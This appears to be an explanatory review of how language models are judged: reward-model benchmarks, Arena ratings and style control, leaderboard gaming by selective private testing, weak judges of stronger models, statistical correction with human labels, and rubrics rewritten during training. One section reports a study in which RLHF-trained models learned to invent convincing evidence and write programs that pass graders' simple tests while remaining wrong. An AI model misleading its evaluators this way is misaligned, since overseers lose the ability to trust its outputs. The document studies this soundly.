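| New, trained on English labels | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Older | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three policies. The policies also trained on different prompts, so this doesn't prove that RM-Bench is misleading. The Arena-Hard judge may also have given higher scores to long answers, which the multilingual reward model tended to reward less.

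JudgeBench may now be close to saturation too. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.875 corresponds to about 94% accuracy if chance agreement is 50%. Judge rankings also depend on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among their 21 could change by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A small section called Ties has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". There the judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

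Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which asks judges to pick the best of four answers instead of two. A judge that picks the better of two answers 95% of the time would pick the right answer over three wrong ones in about 0.95³ = 86% of cases, if its mistakes were independent. The format could explain about 9 of the 20 points, or fewer if the mistakes tend to occur on the same prompts. The rest probably comes from harder material and from prompts that developers hadn't already used for tuning.

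The best score in the paper is 84.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter reward model made by the Chinese company Skywork. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as an LLM judge. The section on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, had the lowest top score, 66.3%.

RewardBench 2 takes most of its prompts from real users, but its verdicts don't record what people preferred. For example, programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate. Malik and colleagues chose questions with verifiable answers because preferences are subjective. A judge can therefore do well on the benchmark without matching people's tastes. An older 8B reward model from Skywork scored 73.1% on it, but only 53.1% on the English writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, where guessing gives 50%.

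To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

The scores were much worse at predicting training results. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from an early version of Tülu 3. Reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built from a different model or trained on different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

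Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in June 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the Ties section, used 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop written guidance for judges, and tested the judges on the rest. Only 60 precise-instruction cases remained for testing, so a score on that section could easily be off by several points. The paper's results also can't be compared directly with those of judges developed without the benchmark's cases.

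### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, avoids a fixed set of answers. Anyone can ask a question, and the answers come from models available that day. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model using the Bradley-Terry formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. (LMSYS is the research group that started the site.)

A reward model scores individual answers, but Arena's formula gives each model a single score and ignores the text of its answers. A program finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. This works better than averaging each model's win rate, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Arena reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings:

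P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating B − rating A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their decisive votes.

### Adjusting ratings for style

Human voters can favour length and formatting too. LMSYS tries to separate the effects of style and content with style control, which adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + γ × style difference)

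For length, the style difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), rescaled to make it comparable with other features. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes. It included similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good model, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

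With style control, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjustment can go too far, because some answers are longer for good reasons. Showing the steps of a calculation adds length and often makes the answer more accurate, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate these effects. Likewise, if people find headings and lists helpful, a rating that removes their effect is a less accurate record of what people want. The method also doesn't adjust for a friendly or flattering tone.

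### The Leaderboard Illusion

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found it worse than some models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the model it released. The votes therefore rated a model that the public couldn't use, even though they were new and came from real people.

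Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an investigation covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in March, before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best result.

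Each rating includes some luck, so choosing the best of several produces a higher score even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the result is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the statistics, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can choose to publish the higher score.

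The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

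Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. The best of 50 such ratings is typically about 2.2 standard errors above the average, and a model with a few thousand votes has a standard error of about 5 points. New votes after release should gradually remove the effect of this luck, but not the advantage of a version the company chose because its style wins votes, which was the concern with Maverick.

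*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

More appearances also give a company more of the questions that Arena users ask. This matters because users repeat questions, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. When the researchers replaced 70% of a small model's training data with Arena data, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in live voting, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set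 of questions. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard's questions came from Arena users.

Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* report similar vote shares for open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%, but that lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper reports another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of about 39%.

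The researchers also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was being shown, but those questions change over time. For example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, retiring one before the questions changed altered the ranking of the others. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller.

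### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated a month after the criticism, allows any company to test several versions of a model before release. If a company tests more than 10 at once, Arena marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public ratings and a list of retired models.

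The platform didn't adopt two of the researchers' main recommendations, which were to publish every private version's score and to limit how many versions a company can test. The ten highest-rated models still appear more often than most others.

Arena has a financial interest in keeping AI companies happy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This doesn't show that payments affect the ratings, but it makes the published votes more important, because outsiders can use them to check the calculations.

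Live voting needs regular corrections too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for both effects, much as it does for style.

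In June Arena introduced a ranking for models that carry out longer tasks, which also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download a file or correct the model. By September Arena had to redefine one of these measures because it rewarded models for fixing mistakes after a correction, which gave the newest models no credit for making fewer mistakes. In October Arena began using an LLM judge to decide whether a model's command had failed, so that part of the ranking now depends on a judge that could become outdated.

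### What new votes can establish

Live votes on a newly released model come from current users judging current answers, but the votes behind an older model's rating can be months old. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes in late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on Arena. It had 72,099 in the early September report, so about 86% of the votes were at least 11 weeks old. This probably matters little if people's choices between two answers are as stable as the earlier Arena data suggest.

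The voters also don't represent everyone who uses AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says they skew toward software developers, and cites a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that makes a tutoring or medical product would need votes from its own users.

Live ratings have no maximum score, but they can still stop separating the best models. In the November report, only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the general text ranking. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, should beat the tenth about 54% of the time. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had the same rating as the older Opus 4.6. In the ranking for building web pages, the top ten spanned 81 points, and Fable 5.2 came first.

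If the best models get similar ratings on everyday questions, they may be about equally good, or voters may not notice the differences between their answers. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because a vote records which answer someone preferred, not whether it was correct. More votes reduce the margin of error, but they don't correct a mistake that most voters miss. Arena also publishes a ranking based on prompts from expert contributors, which should help when the experts can check the answers.

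## Judging a model more capable than the judge

Annotators and Arena voters can miss the same mistake every time. This may happen more often as models improve, even if the judge is familiar with the new model's style and so doesn't suffer from response shift. The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. To rank answers correctly, a judge has to notice their errors.
2. Noticing an error takes nearly as much ability as avoiding it.
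3. On many tasks, the best models are now more capable than most of their judges.

If all three are true, rankings of the best models will become less reliable. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea, that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

### When missed errors change a ranking

Errors that judges miss can change the ranking of models only if they raise some models' scores more than others'.

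*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weak judge can reverse a ranking of models. In its example, the judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions as correct when they match its own. The models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong, so a more accurate model disagrees with the judge more often and scores lower.

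Suppose the judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, model A knows 85 and model B knows 95. Both models know the 80 that the judge knows. On the other 20 the judge is wrong, so it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Model A gets 15 of those 20 wrong and scores 80 + 15 = 95. Model B gets only 5 of them wrong and scores 80 + 5 = 85, so the better model comes second.

Real models don't know everything that a weaker judge knows, so the effect is usually milder. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the general knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test. The ranking changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

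The first premise is also weaker for matters of taste, because a reader can prefer the warmer of two letters without spotting an error in either.

### When checking is easier than answering

Checking a completed sudoku takes far less skill than solving one, so the second premise can't be true of every task. But the premise fits some of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that a model that caught most of a weak model's wrong maths answers missed most of a stronger model's.

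Reference answers can help. *No Free Labels*, a study described in OpenTrain AI's company blog post *LLM Judges Are Measurement Systems, Not Oracles*, found that a judge's ability to grade answers to a question is connected to its ability to answer it. The study also found that a weaker judge with human-written references can beat a stronger judge with machine-written ones. But whoever writes the references needs the knowledge the judge lacks.

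Judges can also use tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* covers judges that carry out explicit checks instead of giving a verdict on the text alone. Running a program can expose a bug that a reader would miss, if a test triggers it. A written critique could similarly help by pointing the judge to a specific line to check.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A company can also accept that its judge makes mistakes, and use a small number of human labels to correct for them. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large set of answers, and both people and the judge grade a small random sample. The company then adds the average difference on the sample to the judge's score:

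corrected estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose people would accept 900 out of 1,000 answers from a new model, and the judge accepts 810 of those 900 and 30 of the other 100. The judge's pass rate for the model is then 84%, which is 6 points too low.

The judge accepts 84% of 20,000 answers. On another 500 answers, people accept 91% and the judge accepts 86%. The corrected estimate is 84 + (91 − 86) = 89%.

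The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it also adds noise. In this example the corrected estimate is less precise than the plain average of the 500 human labels, even though the judge agrees with people 88% of the time. The solution is to combine the two:

final estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human average

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 89 + 0.6 × 91 = 90.2%. With this weight, 500 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 650 would without the judge.

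Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method is more precise if the scores are pass or fail and the company chooses the sample at random.

Other methods estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, and adjust for both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this and lets the rates vary between types of answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such a correction reduces bias once the number of human labels passes roughly:

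2q / (2q − 1)²

Here q is the judge's accuracy, which the formula assumes is the same on good and bad answers. The threshold is about 3 labels for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 110 for one that is right 55% of the time, but a precise estimate takes many more.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a second method on four datasets and found that both beat a small set of expert labels on average. The second method did better overall but was less consistent.

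### Why the judge can save at most half the labels

Even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, they can only make each human label worth a limited number of labels:

maximum factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.24, so the factor is at most 1.32.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds at its task. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels the company needs by at most a factor of 2.

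If a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are bad, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of the answers makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model does. The judge's usefulness depends on which answers it gets wrong.

| Judge's mistakes | Pass rate it reports (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 good answers | 80 | 90 | 556 |
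| Rejects 50 good answers and accepts 50 bad ones | 90 | 90 | 802 |
| Accepts all 100 bad answers | 100 | 90 | 1,000 |

The strictest judge is the most useful because everything it accepts is good, which leaves uncertainty only about the 200 answers it rejects. Half of those are bad, and only people can determine which ones. If the model and the judge were each right 99% of the time, the company would need 505 labels in the best case.

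The judge that wrongly accepts as many outputs as it wrongly rejects gives exactly the right pass rate, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by only a fifth, because the company can't know that the errors cancel until people have checked. The judge that accepts everything is useless, even though it agrees with people 90% of the time.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge with 95% agreement could overrate the weaker of two models by 5 points and underrate the stronger by 5, which would reverse their order even if they were almost 10 points apart.

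The limit rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many, although the actual factor may be much lower. The theorem is therefore discouraging only where judging is about as hard as answering, which the second premise assumes.

The theorem often doesn't cover preference judgments. Dorner and colleagues count a win in a paired comparison as a success, and even a leading model may win only 60% of its comparisons. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is then more accurate than the theorem assumes. The savings can still be small. With these figures, the savings factor is about 1.5 if the judge's mistakes fall equally on wins and losses, and at most 1.8, if every mistake is a win counted as a loss.

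The experiments suggest that large savings are rare in practice. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it still stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

### A model trained to win approval

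Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, so the corrected score doesn't reflect errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to catch.

Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another against one built from human verdicts on similar arguments. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

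The researchers then paid 35 people to grade the reading answers and 10 students to grade the programs. Graders had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 minutes for each program. They could run the programs on their own tests and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers that graders accepted (points) | Graders' error rate, before → after training (%) | Wrong answers that graders accepted, before → after (%) |
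|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that graders wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the grader tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

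These models were not more capable than their graders, who lacked time more than ability. The graders had 3 minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time, while other people had set the answer key for the reading task without a time limit. A company could reduce that problem by paying graders to take longer, but extra time wouldn't help with errors they can't recognise.

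Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious flaws in the training setup. The reward model didn't receive the passage as input, so it couldn't identify the right answer. The code also cut the passage so short that about 88% of the training questions were unanswerable from what remained. Because of these flaws, the policy could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

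Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading task with the Arena-based reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages shortened again and the other changes kept, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference.

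They didn't repeat the human grading or retrain the programming model. The programming model's setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the passage because real graders don't have time to check long documents. This is reasonable to study, but they should have described it in the paper. Their results show that training against a poorly informed judge can make errors harder for people to catch, but aren't a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be with a well-informed judge.

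Wen and colleagues mention several ways to help graders, including model-written critiques, test cases and debates. They note that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

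The researchers' first scores were almost useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence afterward. The final test uses only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals. For these, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

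The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The rest scored no better than chance, with the lowest at about 41%. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions included the same advice against this that the researchers received.

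With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% by luck. Fable 5's result may be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But a proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so the test provides less evidence than 92 independent pairs would.

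The human estimate of 77% also has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, because it comes from 85 pairs. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time and information.

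A larger test would not settle what counts as a correct verdict, because the labels record which proposal a researcher preferred, not which project would have produced better research. In the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A model that predicted results better than the researchers would sometimes correctly disagree with them, and the test would count those verdicts as errors.

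*TastyBench* avoids relying on experts' preferences by asking models to predict how quickly papers will collect citations. Frontier models were also bad at this, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. Carrying out both projects in a pair of proposals would test them better, but would cost much more.

### Expert grading of professional work

The third premise, that models have overtaken their judges, doesn't yet hold for all professional work. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 business questions based on cases they had worked on, such as a decision that requires consulting a German works council. Two experts graded every answer from six models against general criteria and a checklist for that question, and ranked the answers by preference. The best model, Fable 5, passed on 56.9% of questions, while human experts'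 answers to 33 of the questions passed 92.4% of the time.

That gap probably exaggerates the experts' advantage. The experts who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and helped set the checklists, so they knew what a passing answer had to include. Question writers also had to revise each question until Claude Haiku 4.5's answer met at most 60% of the checklist. The preference rankings are better evidence because graders didn't know who had written each answer. They ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

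Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade all the answers. None of the six models being graded came from DeepSeek, which reduces the risk of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. DeepSeek v4-Pro ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, on both the general criteria and the checklists. Its rankings were also closer to individual experts' rankings than the experts' rankings were to one another.

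| Model | Experts' average score (1–5) | DeepSeek's average score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

Arnal and colleagues measured the close match with Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the answers. DeepSeek's more extreme scores therefore can't explain the match by themselves, though they dismiss it as an artefact of those scores. A more likely explanation is that DeepSeek's grading was less noisy than a single expert's. If DeepSeek is weaker than the best models it graded, as seems likely, the close match is evidence against the pessimistic argument. But the expert-written checklists may have supplied knowledge it lacked. The differences between these models were also large, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek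 could separate two models of nearly equal quality.

The experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading, with each expert taking about 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, adding one new model would take about 690 hours. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions were enough to rank these six models reliably, which would reduce the work to about 250 hours. The original experts become harder to bring back as time passes, and new graders would give somewhat different scores, so they would also have to regrade some of the old answers to make the comparison fair.

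In medical grading, a judge's reliability can vary widely within one task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study that compared experts and LLM judges on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. One overall agreement rate would not show which aspects the judge grades unreliably.

Kim gives formulas for how many expert ratings an evaluation needs when a judge has rated everything. The formulas use R², an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 judge ratings and wants the precision that 200 expert ratings alone would give. It needs 65 expert ratings if R² is 0.7, and about 105 if R² is 0.5, which is the most that Dorner and colleagues' theorem allows when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

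The hospital can reduce the number of expert ratings it needs slightly further by assigning more of them to the items the judge grades badly. In another of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items of a type it grades well (R² of 0.8) and 500 of a type it grades badly (R² of 0.3). Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings used alone then takes 94 expert ratings, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. Sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101.

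If the hospital runs the pilot study on an older model's answers, and the new model's mistakes are harder for the judge to notice, the pilot's estimate of R² will be too high and the hospital will collect too few expert ratings.

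## Scoring rubrics rewritten during training

Developers use rubrics to train policies as well as to grade finished models. During training, an LLM judge checks each answer against the rubric's criteria, and the policy learns to meet them. Once every answer meets every criterion, the policy can learn nothing more from the rubric. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore change the rubric during training, based on the policy's latest answers.

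### When every answer gets full marks

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a policy gives four answers to the question "How can I test for carbon dioxide?" An answer's score is the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns.

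| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names limewater | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says it turns milky | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says to bubble the gas through it | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score on three criteria** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns that sulphur dioxide does the same | 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Score on four criteria** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Advantage on four criteria** | | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

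With three criteria, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even though D is the best answer. Adding the fourth criterion makes the advantages nonzero. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, giving that criterion a weight of 1 would produce the same advantages. When only one criterion separates the answers, it determines the whole update, even if it is unimportant.

Regular rubric updates don't guarantee a useful signal, because all the answers to a prompt can still tie. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write both the answers and the rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. After 200 steps, all the answers tied on 32 of 100 test prompts. That number was 27 to 29 at the next three checkpoints and 44 after 1,000 steps. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average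 score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

### How DynamicRubric trains its rubric writer

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, describes a system that writes a new rubric for each group of answers:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A second model, the rubric generator, receives the prompt and all eight answers in no particular order. It writes yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.
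3. A third model, the verifier, checks every answer against every criterion. The verifier never changes.

The generator learns from two rewards. The first favours criteria that separate the policy's answers:

separation reward = sum of w × v × (1 − v) / sum of w

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion scores 0 if all eight answers meet it, 0.11 if only one does, and the maximum of 0.25 if half do.

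This reward would stay the same if every "yes" became a "no", so it can't show which side of a split is better. The second reward supplies a direction. It uses Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The verifier applies the new criteria to those seven answers, which the generator hasn't seen, and the generator earns more when the resulting scores match the ranking:

anchor reward = sum over pairs of ln(sigmoid(S_i − S_j)) / ((j − i) × 2^(i − 1))

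S_i is the score of the answer ranked i-th, and j is the rank of the lower answer. The logarithm is the reward-model penalty with its sign reversed. The divisor gives most weight to the top of the list. Comparing the first answer with the second counts in full, the first with the third counts half, and the sixth with the seventh counts 1/32.

In each round, the researchers first hold the policy fixed and train the generator on the policy's answers. They then hold the generator fixed and train the policy on the generator's rubrics. This fits the definition of co-evolution in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which requires that both parts change and that each affects how the other changes next.

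To test whether the rubric generator needs current answers, the researchers ran one round starting from Qwen3-8B, then trained one copy of the resulting generator on the new policy's answers and another on the original policy's. The copy trained on the new answers improved more, while the other sometimes got worse. The new policy also gained more on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat when trained against the updated generator than against the one from round one. These results parallel Singh and colleagues' finding that judges grade new answers better after training on them, but they cover only a single update.

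The full system also beat fixed rubrics. The table shows Qwen3-8B's win rates in percent after different kinds of training, with two LLM judges.

| Source of the training signal | AlpacaEval 2, DeepSeek judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 judge | Arena-Hard 2, DeepSeek judge | Arena-Hard 2, GPT-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 70B reward model | 35.2 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
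| Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 58.5 | 54.1 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B generator | 67.1 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 19.7 |

The 70B reward model was more accurate than the trained generator on four of six preference benchmarks, but it was a much worse training signal.

The generator's own improvement is harder to interpret because a tie for first place counts as a mistake. Its average accuracy on those six benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 58.1%. Before training, it scored 36.4% on JudgeBench, where each item has only two answers, so it must have produced many ties. On AEOLLM, a benchmark with longer lists of answers, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, while nDCG, a measure of the whole ranking with a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. Much of what the generator learned in training was probably how to break ties.

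That would also explain why the separation reward alone reached 56.9%, compared with 52.7% for the anchor reward alone. The generator is instructed to phrase each criterion so that "yes" is good. It can therefore often get the direction right from what Qwen3-8B already treats as a good answer, without the Nectar rankings.

### RACE and the timing of updates

DynamicRubric changes its generator in planned rounds. RACE, the system that Chen and colleagues built after measuring the ties, decides when to update from the scores themselves. One copy of Qwen3-8B again writes both answers and rubrics, and a small fixed judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores eight answers to each prompt. RACE then sorts the groups:

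- If the scores differ enough, the group trains the policy.
- If the scores are nearly tied and the answers are nearly identical, RACE skips the group.
- If the scores are nearly tied but the answers differ, RACE blames the rubric. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for rubric training.

RACE starts training the rubric writer when the smoothed share of groups with uniformly high scores passes a threshold, initially 40%. It returns to training the policy when the rubric writer's average reward stops rising. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training, aiming for phases of about 25 steps for the policy and 12 for the rubric writer, so the developer still influences the schedule.

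A new rubric earns this reward on each stored pair:

rubric reward = new score gap / max(size of old score gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.9 and 0.8. A new rubric that scores them 0.85 and 0.80 earns a reward of 0.5, and one that reverses their order gets a negative reward. Matching the old gap of 0.1 earns the maximum. The new rubric needs a wider gap than the old one to earn the maximum only when the old gap was below 0.05. The reward also treats whichever answer the old rubric scored higher as the better one, so if the old rubric had the order wrong, the reward trains the rubric writer to repeat the mistake.

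After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM, an earlier system that switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps, averaged 71.3, and training with rubrics from GPT-4.1 gave 71.0. RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks, though by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on two of them. It needed only 200 rubric updates, compared with EvoLM's 500.

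The advantage depends on RACE's settings. The average fell to 71.4 when Chen and colleagues lowered the target phase lengths to 10 and 5 steps, and also when they lowered the target share of groups to withhold from policy training from 20% to 10%. Either change removes nearly all of the lead over EvoLM. They also took their baseline scores from earlier reports, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

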